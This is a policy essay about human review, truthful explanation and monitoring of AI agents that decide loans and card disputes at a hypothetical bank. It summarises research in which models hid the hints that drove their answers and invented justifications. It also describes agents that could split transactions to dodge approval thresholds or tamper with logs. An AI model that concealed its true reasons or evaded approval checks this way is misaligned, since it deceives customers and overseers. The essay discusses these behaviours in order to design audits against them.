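In the third row, Larch pays for 500 hours of review and prevents two errors. Counting only the mistakes caught would make this review look like a success. The errors may not be equally harmful, since wrongly paying a claim costs the bank money, while wrongly rejecting one costs a customer money.

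A better agent makes the reviewer's job harder. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people put in less effort as an AI improves, so a very good system can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters, and those with the better AI judged applications less accurately. Suppose Larch's agent improves until it is wrong in only 0.5% of disputes, so that its reviewers see an error once every ten hours, and suppose they catch a fifth of those errors. Customers are better off because 40 errors remain instead of 100. But catching each error now takes 50 hours of review instead of five, and Larch could probably use those hours better elsewhere.

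### What happens as trust grows

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of the company's coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

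Anthropic's explanation amounts to a shift from a human in the loop, who approves each action, to a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and steps in when needed. This can work well for programmers, who see the results quickly and can often undo them. They most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction. A loan officer monitoring refusals would not know to step in over a missing payslip, because nothing on the screen would show that it was missing. Anthropic warns that findings from its coding product may not apply to other fields.

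*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, is less reassuring. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Better agents could explain some of this, but approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The study did not measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

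How a company asks for approval seems to matter too. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans its agent submits. Some of that difference must be because most single actions are harmless. Still, it suggests that Larch should ask its officers to decide once on the whole case, with the evidence attached, rather than approve each step.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

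Human review can become cursory when a company measures only speed, as ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 about the US health insurer Cigna. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or procedure. If it was not, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

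At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours if each had taken three minutes. Former employees said that doctors approved the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said. Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. PXDX was a fixed list, not an AI agent, but doctors could have just as little to do if an agent drafted the denials.

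Before PXDX, Cigna paid many small claims without question because a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. One internal presentation estimated that adding a nerve test to the PXDX list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a real review would have cost. The cost of review had protected patients from such denials. They lost that protection when doctors could sign denials quickly without a real review, though the letters still carried a doctor's name.

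Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean 80% of all refusals were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors examined claims before rejecting them, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no patient lost care. The system's designer said that it targeted unneeded or harmful care, and that lower costs benefit everyone.

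Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, pointing to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025).

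The case has not yet established whether the denials were unlawful. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides say that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed March 2027 as the deadline for finishing arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court had set the trial for November that year. A signature therefore does not automatically end a case, but resolving the case can take more than four years.

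### Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look legitimate. An agency can justify adopting such a tool by saying that somebody checks its output, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when the tool fails.

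Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Walter (2023), writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act, similarly proposed testing human oversight and ending reliance on it where it fails to prevent harm.

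One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. The loan officers in Wang and colleagues' experiment improved on a good algorithm, and HIIG, a German research institute that studied consumer lending, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Another is that poor review is a reason to give reviewers more time and better evidence rather than remove them, because without them the customer would have nobody to persuade.

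These replies weaken Green's first claim but not his conclusion. If review works in some conditions and fails in others, a company that relies on it should have to show which conditions it has created. Green wrote about governments, and the public will never vote on whether to approve Larch's agent, but a bank examiner could ask for the same evidence. Larch would then have to produce the share of mistakes its reviewers catch, not just a policy stating that a human approves each refusal.

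### Designing a better review

Reviewers need the authority to disagree with the AI and no reason to fear using it. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Pay also matters. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers, but they avoided the explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. Larch should therefore not tie its reviewers' pay to repayment or to the number of files they clear.

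Giving reviewers more time solves only part of the problem. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it did make their resulting estimates less accurate. An officer who has plenty of time but sees the agent's conclusion first may still look only for reasons to agree with it.

Larch can instead show the evidence before the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The loan officer could open the payslips and type in the nurse's monthly income before seeing the agent's figure. If he entered $4,000 and the agent had $3,600, he would have to find out why they differed. This takes much less time than deciding the whole case from scratch. It would not prevent every mistake, since the pathologists also answered first and some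 still gave up correct estimates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that agreeing is not the easier choice.

An AI's explanations can help reviewers, but they can also make reviewers trust bad advice more. They work best when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made the best decisions when they had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. Without records such as payslips, a loan officer can't check the explanation against the applicant's actual finances.

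To find out whether any of this works, Larch can plant test cases, as Anthropic did. Airports do the same by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays. Larch might add 100 disputes with known mistakes each month, such as a tracking number for another address, and have software stop those decisions from taking effect. Reviewing them would take five hours. If reviewers caught 50 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Larch should tell staff that there are test cases, but not which disputes they are. The method measures only how often reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so Larch should keep adding copies of real failures that customers report.

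Override rates are easier to collect but are much less informative on their own. A reviewer who overturned 2% of disputes at random would match the agent's error rate, but only about four of every 200 decisions he overturned would have been wrong. Larch should therefore have someone else recheck a sample of both the overrides and the approvals. If a reviewer starts overriding the agent less often, his catch rate on the planted cases can show whether he has learned when to trust it or has stopped reading.

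Finally, Larch can concentrate its reviewers on the doubtful cases. Suppose software flags 2,000 of the 10,000 disputes, and these contain 150 of the 200 errors. The same 500 hours now allow 15 minutes per case. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the flagged cases, they correct 120, compared with 100 when they spend three minutes on every dispute. If they catch fewer than two-thirds, Larch would correct more errors by reviewing every dispute.

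Whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes depends on flagging the right cases. Anthropic found that its agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that agents have some ability to recognize when they need help. But an agent that has overlooked a payslip has no reason to flag the file. Larch should also flag files that fail outside checks, such as those where the income figure doesn't match the applicant's bank deposits, and send reviewers a random sample of the rest.

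Sending doubtful cases to a person can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which an uncertain model leans toward approving a loan, but the lender overrides it and refuses. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, that group would have been better off with the model alone. This is another reason for Larch to track overrides by group.

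### When a signature only moves the blame

Suppose the nurse complains and Larch replies that a loan officer approved the decision to refuse her loan. If he had her payslips, enough time to read them and the power to approve the loan, the bank gave her a real chance of a correct decision, even if he made a mistake. If he saw only the agent's summary, he could not have discovered the missing income, however careful he was. In that case his approval didn't help her, but it protected Larch by letting the bank name an employee who made the decision.

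A randomised trial inside several banks could show how often review is of the first kind. Some employees would see the agent's proposal first, others would see the evidence first, and a third group would decide without the agent. All three groups would receive planted mistakes, and researchers would count both the errors employees caught and the sound decisions they overturned. Telling a 50% catch rate from a 40% one takes about 385 planted cases per group. If Larch compared only the first two groups and split 100 planted cases a month between them, it would need almost eight months.

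The length is useful in itself, because reviewers may become less careful between the first week and the thirtieth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to measure such changes. *Better Together?* (2025), a trial of risk scores in child protection, assigned whole households to one group or the other, so a family that came back stayed in the same group. Larch could likewise keep repeat applicants in their original group.

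*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su et al., 2025) is a registered trial that gives an AI assistant to a random group of a bank's loan officers and is due to end on 30 September 2026. It examines when officers follow accurate advice and ignore inaccurate advice. The results will be directly relevant to agents that assist staff, as most agents at large banks now do. They will be less relevant to an agent that decides 800 refusals a month and leaves a person to find the 16 that are wrong.

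## Whether an agent's decision can be explained truthfully

A loan officer who reads only the agent's summary relies on the agent's account of its own decision, and so does the nurse when she reads her adverse action notice. Larch Bank has to tell her why it refused her, but the stated reason helps her little if it is only a plausible guess.

People who ask for an explanation may want one of three things. The nurse wants a reason she can act on or dispute, such as "debt payments too high for income". An auditor wants evidence, such as which documents the agent opened, what figure it took from each and which version of the policy it applied. An engineer may want to know what happened inside the model, for instance why it mistook the second hospital's payslips for copies of the first's. To give the nurse an accurate reason, Larch needs the auditor's evidence but doesn't need to understand the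 model's internals.

### What US customers are owed

Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

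This makes the lender describe its decision accurately but doesn't require the facts behind it to be correct, so a notice that cites the nurse's income would pass even though the agent's figure was wrong. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. The bureau accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence", so Larch could write "income" and never mention the $3,600. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will close this gap in January, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan.

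The commentary on Regulation B was written for decisions made with scorecards or by people. When a creditor uses a scorecard to refuse an applicant, the reasons it gives must come from the factors scored. In a "judgmental system", the reasons must come from the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". Regulation B counts any method other than a statistically sound scorecard as judgmental, so an agent that weighs a whole file is probably a judgmental system, even though no person makes the decision.

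The bureau once explained how these rules apply to AI. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB (2023) later added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if the real one is missing. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient income" as the reason would probably break the law.

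The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers, counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how to keep using them in court (NCLC, 2025). Lenders must still give true reasons because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B. The July 2026 changes to the regulation concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). However, the bureau no longer offers guidance on what the duty means for an algorithm.

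The cardholder is better placed because, if Larch rejects his claim about the chair, Regulation Z entitles him to a written explanation and, if he asks, copies of the documents that show he owes the money. He could then see that the tracking number belongs to someone else's parcel. Most states require insurers to explain a rejected claim based on the policy and the facts. A shop that refuses a refund generally doesn't have to explain why.

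### What European customers are owed

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the bureau gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. It said it had given certain data about her equal weight and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret. Evidently an explanation can contradict the decision even when no language model is involved.

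In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. A company cannot meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. An agent's full log would probably fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

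A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer has a separate right to check the data itself, so a nurse refused in Frankfurt could ask for her file and find the $3,600.

The right to an explanation covers automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include a score that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. The customer can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. This would help a borrower whose application a loan officer refused on an agent's advice.

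It is unclear whether a borrower can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Union's July amendments did not change it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, but the borrower could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which already includes credit scoring.

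### A score of 590 against a cut-off of 620

A scorecard shows what a truthful explanation looks like when the method is simple. Suppose a plumber applies to Larch and scores 590 points but needs 620. The CFPB accepts two ways to find the reasons for rejecting him. Larch can compare his points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants.

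| Factor | His points | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of limits | 110 | 140 | 30 | 142 | 32 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 120 | 138 | 18 | 158 | 38 |
| Recent applications for credit | 100 | 109 | 9 | 111 | 11 |
| Length of credit history | 140 | 128 | –12 | 130 | –10 |
| Time at current address | 120 | 109 | –11 | 110 | –10 |
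| Total | 590 | 624 | 34 | 651 | 61 |

Both methods give the same three reasons, but card balances come first under one and missed payments under the other. The notice would be truthful either way, because each factor did lower his score. Even when the score is a simple sum, the "main" reason depends on which comparison is used.

A counterfactual explanation shows the plumber what would have changed the outcome. He owes $8,500 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If he paid off just over $5,500, leaving less than $3,000, he would score 140 points for that factor instead of 110 and reach exactly 620. He could also wait six months, when his one missed payment would be more than two years old, which would add 45 points. Which change is smaller depends on whether he is shorter of money or time, so a bank that offers only one may well choose the wrong one for him. The bank should also warn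 him that the cut-off could move before he reapplies.

A counterfactual would be much more useful to the nurse than "insufficient income". With payments of $1,500 a month and a 40% limit, she needed an income of $3,750 a month. If the notice included this figure, she would see at once that something was wrong, because she earns $4,000.

### Shapley values and where they mislead

In models more complex than a scorecard, the effect of one factor can depend on another. For example, a high card balance may matter little alone but a great deal after a missed payment. Lenders often use Shapley values to divide the result among the factors, a method Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project.

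Suppose a more complex model gives a typical applicant 640 points. The plumber's card balances alone would lower this score by 10 points, and so would his missed payment alone, but together they lower it by 50, to 590. If we start with the typical applicant and add the plumber's balances first, they lower the score by 10 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 40. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers it by 10 and the balances by 40. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, so each factor gets –25.

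For *n* factors, the value for factor *i* is the sum, over every group *S* of the other factors, of

|*S*|! (*n* – |*S*| – 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) – *v*(*S*)]

where *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the factors in *S* take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. Twenty factors have more than a million such groups, so software usually estimates the values. For a plain scorecard, this calculation gives the same "points lost" as the table, which is a good argument for using it in adverse action notices.

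However, a Shapley value is easily mistaken for advice. If the plumber fixed his balances, only the missed payment's 10-point penalty would remain, and he would pass with 630. But the Shapley value might lead him to conclude that fixing them would gain him only 25 points and leave him at 615, too low to pass.

The values can also hide a reason by splitting it between related factors. If the model used both the number of missed payments and the months since the last one, the 38 points in the table might become 19 and 19. Each would then rank below card balances, although missed payments as a whole counted against him more. Larch can reduce this problem by grouping related factors before it ranks them. A lender that wants to mislead is harder to guard against. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race, but not on the artificial cases that explanation software uses,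 so the software did not list race among the main reasons.

Even an accurate Shapley value only explains how the figures the model received affected its decision. It can show that the nurse was denied a loan because of the $3,600 income figure, but not that the figure was wrong.

### Why an agent's own reasons are harder to trust

An agent that decides the case itself has no list of points to divide. Larch could treat each fact in the file as a factor and run the agent with different combinations, but ten facts make 1,024 combinations, and the agent's answer may vary between runs. Asking the agent for its reasons takes much less computation.

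A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by producing text that plausibly follows what it has read. "Income too low for the requested amount" plausibly follows almost any refusal. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the answer because the model reads it as it goes. But something else in the customer's file may also have influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

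In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C or data that appeared to reveal the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a customer should not take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

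In a further test, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time but, in most of the test settings, mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it invented an argument for the wrong answer instead. Similarly, if a bank tuned its dispute agent to close cases quickly, the agent could cite the evidence for a rejection when the real cause was the reward for speed.

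Those models are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. How often a model disclosed the hint varied systematically with its architecture, its training and the kind of hint. Larch therefore cannot assume that a newer or larger model gives more honest reasons, and would have to test the model it uses.

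A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines the gap between a model's private reasoning and the answer that users see. In its reasoning, a model may mention a hint it was given, then leave the hint out of its answer. An auditor with the full log could therefore find a reason that the customer's letter omits. But even the full log can mislead the auditor. The paper cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers read models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding.

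*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026) used a gentler hint, in which the user suggests an answer but adds "I'm not sure". When the researchers looked for cases in which the hint had corrected a wrong answer without being mentioned in the reasoning, they had to exclude only three in which the model admitted deferring to the user. They also found that metrics for detecting such reasoning fail when models are wrong, which is when a refused customer would need them.

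All these experiments used exam questions. A loan file gives a model more legitimate reasons to cite, but also more information that could sway it improperly, such as the nurse's neighbourhood or an awkward phrase in her email. The results are a good reason to test an agent's stated reasons before accepting them, but they do not show how often the reasons in a real refusal letter would be false.

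### Making the stated reason the real one

Larch could let an interpretable model make the decision. If the agent only collected the facts, and the scorecard and 40% rule determined the outcome, software could work out the reasons from the calculation and the agent could not invent them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterward, because they often lose little or no accuracy. Her argument is strongest for tables of figures, such as credit data, and weaker for the immigrant whose ten years of rent receipts can't be counted in the scorecard. An interpretable model also wouldn't explain how the agent arrived at $3,600.

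To explain a decision truthfully, Larch needs a record of each fact and rule the agent used. The entry for the nurse's income could list the payslips the agent used, with the page and amount for each, and the rule that turned them into a monthly figure. Anyone who compared the entry with her uploads would see that it included nothing from the second hospital. Ordinary software should create as much of the record as possible, because if the agent writes in its own entry that it "considered all employment", that claim also has to be verified.

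A record has a limit when the agent decides the case itself. It can show that the agent read a fact but not how much the fact mattered. Larch can find out by changing the facts and running the case again. Suppose an agent gets the nurse's income right at $4,000 but still refuses her, citing insufficient income. Larch runs three versions of her file 20 times each:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
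|---|---|
| $4,000 a month from two employers | 18 |
| $5,000 a month from two employers | 16 |
| $4,000 a month from one employer | 2 |

A higher income hardly helps, but having a single employer changes the result almost every time. The stated reason for the refusal is false, and the real reason may break the rule against discounting part-time income. Larch should not send the letter or issue the refusal.

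If two problems would each justify a refusal alone, fixing only one won't change the decision even though both reasons are true, so Larch should also change facts in pairs. Larch also has to keep the exact version of the model and the tools that made the decision. The test can only expose influences that someone thinks to vary, so it may miss the awkward phrase in the email.

It is affordable, though. Running the original and four altered versions of each of Larch's 800 monthly refusals ten times would take 40,000 runs. At ten cents a run, this would cost $4,000, or $5 per refusal, compared with $25 for a human review. Larch could finish well within the 30-day deadline.

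These remedies work best together. When a decision comes from the scorecard, Larch should keep a record supporting each figure and print the figures in the notice. An agent that decides cases on its own judgement should have to pass the rerun test before any refusal goes out. Attempts to read the model's internal activity are worth pursuing, but a bank cannot yet base a notice on them.

### Whether human reasons are any better

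Defenders of agents can object that people don't know their own reasons either, so it would be odd to hold software to a standard that people don't meet. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody volunteered that position had mattered. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent may just as sincerely say that the reason was her income.

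The usual reply is that the law requires reasons that the customer can check and contest, not a report of what went on in anyone's head. If Larch says that the nurse's income is $3,600, she can prove that it is $4,000, whatever the officer or the agent was actually thinking. On this view, an agent's reasons are good enough if they are specific, are based on the file and would justify the refusal under Larch's policy.

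This reply is right about the officer's private thoughts, but a reason can be checkable, and even true of the applicant, without having affected the decision. If Larch cites the plumber's card balances when the agent actually refused him because of his neighbourhood, he may spend $5,500 paying them down and be refused again. He also won't learn that he has a discrimination complaint. US law requires disclosure of the factors actually considered, and the EU's court requires disclosure of the principles actually applied, so a reason that merely could have justified the refusal is not enough under either.

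An agent's reasons are easier to test than a loan officer's, even if they are no more truthful to begin with. Larch can have an agent decide the same case 20 times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier attempts, which it can't do with an officer. The bank benefits from this only if it runs the test.

### Planting the true cause

Researchers could settle much of this by adapting the hint experiments to loan files. They would take several thousand old applications and add to some of them a detail that should not matter, such as a branch manager's remark that the applicant "seems unreliable". Agents and loan officers would decide matched files with and without the remark. If it raised the refusal rate, researchers would count how often the notices mentioned it. They should test agents built on the models that banks use today, and judge both the agents' private reasoning and the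 letter the customer would receive.

If agents disclosed the planted cause about as often as loan officers did, the objection that people's stated reasons are just as unreliable would succeed, and existing notice rules would protect customers roughly as well as they do now. If agents disclosed it less often, regulators would have good reason to bar agents from deciding on their own judgement unless the lender tests the reasons for each refusal.

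A second study should test the notices on people. Volunteers could each receive a set of payslips and a refusal letter based on a wrong income figure. Some letters would give only the reason, some would add the income figure the bank used, and some would also state the income that would have led to approval. Researchers would count how many people in each group found the mistake. Printing one or two extra numbers costs a lender almost nothing, so even a modest improvement would justify requiring them.

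## Whether monitoring finds failures in time

If the nurse's refusal letter includes the $3,600 income figure, she may spot the mistake herself. If it doesn't, Larch Bank has to find the mistake by monitoring the agent, which means checking its work after launch. A flaw that causes ten wrongful refusals a month harms ten people if Larch finds it within a month, and 120 if finding it takes a year.

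### What a decision log has to hold

To reconstruct a decision months later, Larch needs a log that software writes while the agent works.

| The log records | In the nurse's case | What Larch can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | The model release and instructions in use that day | Whether the mistake began with an update |
| Inputs | Every payslip she uploaded | Whether the second hospital's payslips arrived |
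| Tool calls and their results | The files the agent opened and the text it got back | Whether it opened those payslips |
| Rules applied | The 40% limit and the policy's version number | Whether it used the current policy |
| Approvals | The loan officer's name and what his screen showed | Whether he could have noticed the mistake |
| Outcome | The refusal, the notice and any later complaint | Whether she needs a remedy |

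The results of tool calls matter because Larch may be unable to repeat the decision. The agent could answer differently the second time, and the vendor may have retired the model.

Much of this information is usually scattered. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists fragmented logs among the barriers to monitoring. At Larch, the payslips might be in a document store, the tool calls on a supplier's servers and the letter in a mailing system. An investigator can match these records quickly only if all three use the same case number.

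Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at Deloitte recommend that banks give each agent a unique ID and keep unalterable logs of its tool use. Futurium's *Article 14 at runtime* suggests a hash chain, a simple way to reveal tampering, for the logs that the EU's AI Act requires. Software computes a short code from each entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could also recompute the codes, so Larch should store the latest code somewhere else. Monitoring can also fail when agents can affect it, and some US banks now keep records where their agents can't reach them, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

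### How long to keep it

A complete log of the nurse's case would contain her payslips, her debts and perhaps an email about her health. Keeping more of this information increases what a thief or a curious employee at Larch can find.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application records for 25 months after they notify her of the decision. Regulations Z and E require banks to keep evidence of compliance for two years. But a borrower has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that deletes everything after 25 months may destroy evidence that either side needs. In Europe, the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

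Larch could keep a short record of the figures, versions, rules and reasons for at least five years. It could put the documents in a separate store, require investigators to give a reason for opening them, and delete them sooner unless someone has complained. After the deletion, Larch could still see that the agent used $3,600, but it would have to rely on the nurse's own copies to tell that the figure was wrong.

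### Signals and what they miss

Larch can't reread every log, so it also needs signals that tell it where to look.

| Signal | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The approval rate or mix of cases shifts | The agent has become stricter or misclassifies cases | An airline has collapsed and its passengers want refunds |
| More appeals succeed | The agent rejects valid claims | Customers have started sending better evidence |
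| Complaints rise | A new fault | Larch has made it easier to complain |
| A gap between customer groups grows | A flaw that affects one kind of customer | Chance, if the group is small |
| The agent takes unusual steps | It skips evidence or avoids approvals | A better model needs fewer steps |

Larch can distinguish a change in the agent from a change in its customers by giving the agent the same few hundred old disputes every day. Any lasting change in the answers must then come from the agent or its tools.

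Monitoring totals, such as by capping rejections, catches only large faults. Larch usually makes about 100 rejections a day, and chance alone would move that number between roughly 83 and 117. A fault that wrongly rejected 50 people a month would add fewer than two rejections a day, so nobody would notice it in the total.

Appeals are also an unreliable way to detect failures. Cigna expected people to appeal 5% of its automated denials. If the same share of those 50 people appealed, Larch would receive only two or three appeals a month. Rao and colleagues point out that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can. When an appeal succeeds, Larch should therefore look for other cases with the same cause.

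Gaps between groups take time to detect. Suppose 200 loan applicants a month have two employers, and a flaw lowers the number of them Larch approves from 110 to 100. Chance could easily explain a drop of ten in one month. After four months the total drop would be 40, which chance would rarely produce, but by then Larch would have wrongly refused 40 people.

The agent's steps can give an earlier warning. If it usually opens six documents before rejecting a claim and now opens three, Larch can see this the same day. Goss and colleagues warn that several agents working together could learn to avoid approval thresholds even though each step follows the rules. At Larch, for instance, one agent might split a $580 dispute into two of $290, and another might credit both without the approval required for a credit above $300.

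### A random check of 200 disputes

Suppose the dispute agent gets 0.5% of its 10,000 monthly cases seriously wrong, for example by rejecting a valid claim. This harms 50 customers a month. If Larch rechecks 200 random cases, it will find one of these mistakes on average, but its chance of finding at least one is only about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). If the employees doing the check recognise only half of the mistakes they see, the chance falls to 39%.

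One mistake in 200 checked cases is compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%, or between one and about 275 customers a month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, Larch would need to check about 600 cases a month. At 15 minutes each, this would take 150 hours, roughly one full-time job. That seems reasonable for an agent that does the work of sixteen people.

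Targeted sampling can do much better with the same 200 checks. Suppose software flags 1,000 disputes for reasons such as a tracking number that doesn't match the cardholder's address.

| Where Larch takes its 200 cases | Mistakes it finds on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 disputes | 1 | About 63% |
| 1,000 flagged disputes that contain 40 of the 50 mistakes | 8 | Over 99% |
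| 1,000 flagged disputes that contain 2 of the 50 mistakes | 0.4 | About a third |

Larch doesn't know in advance whether its flags will catch the agent's failures. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Larch might flag large disputes because disputes are easy to sort by amount, even if the agent mostly fails on small ones.

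Splitting the checks between flagged cases and the rest is safer. With 150 flagged cases and 50 others, Larch would have a better than 99% chance of finding a mistake if the flags were good, and about a 45% chance if they were bad. It must then count the two groups separately, because applying the 4% error rate of the well-chosen flagged group to all 10,000 disputes would suggest 400 victims instead of 50.

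### Why refused loans are harder

A carrier can later confirm where a disputed parcel went, but Larch never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An agent can therefore become too strict while the bank's figures improve. Suppose Larch approves 1,200 of 2,000 applicants, and 48 default. After an update, the agent would approve only 1,000 of the same 2,000, and 25 would default. Larch's report would show that defaults had fallen by almost half. But the agent would have refused 200 more people to prevent 23 defaults, and the other 177 would have repaid.

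Larch can still check whether the agent followed the policy. An employee who adds up the payslips in a refused file can find a mistake like the one in the nurse's case the next day. If 16 of the 800 monthly refusals are wrong in this way, a random check of 200 refusals would find about four of them. Larch should also check lapsed applications, because an applicant who gave up after a third request for the same document won't appear among the refusals.

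Such a check can't show whether the 40% limit itself excludes people who would repay. A credit bureau could later tell Larch, without naming anyone, how many refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This takes a year or more and leaves out anyone other lenders also refused. Larch could find out whether those people would repay only by making trial loans to some of them.

### When the dashboard improves and the decisions get worse

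Monitoring can do harm if Larch turns a badly chosen measure into a target. Suppose managers want the agent to close disputes quickly. A claim that the bank upholds takes 20 days, because the merchant has time to respond, while a rejection takes one day. If Larch upholds 7,000 claims and rejects 3,000, the average is 14.3 days. If the agent wrongly rejects 1,000 of those 7,000 valid claims, the average falls to 12.4 days, which appears on the dashboard as an improvement.

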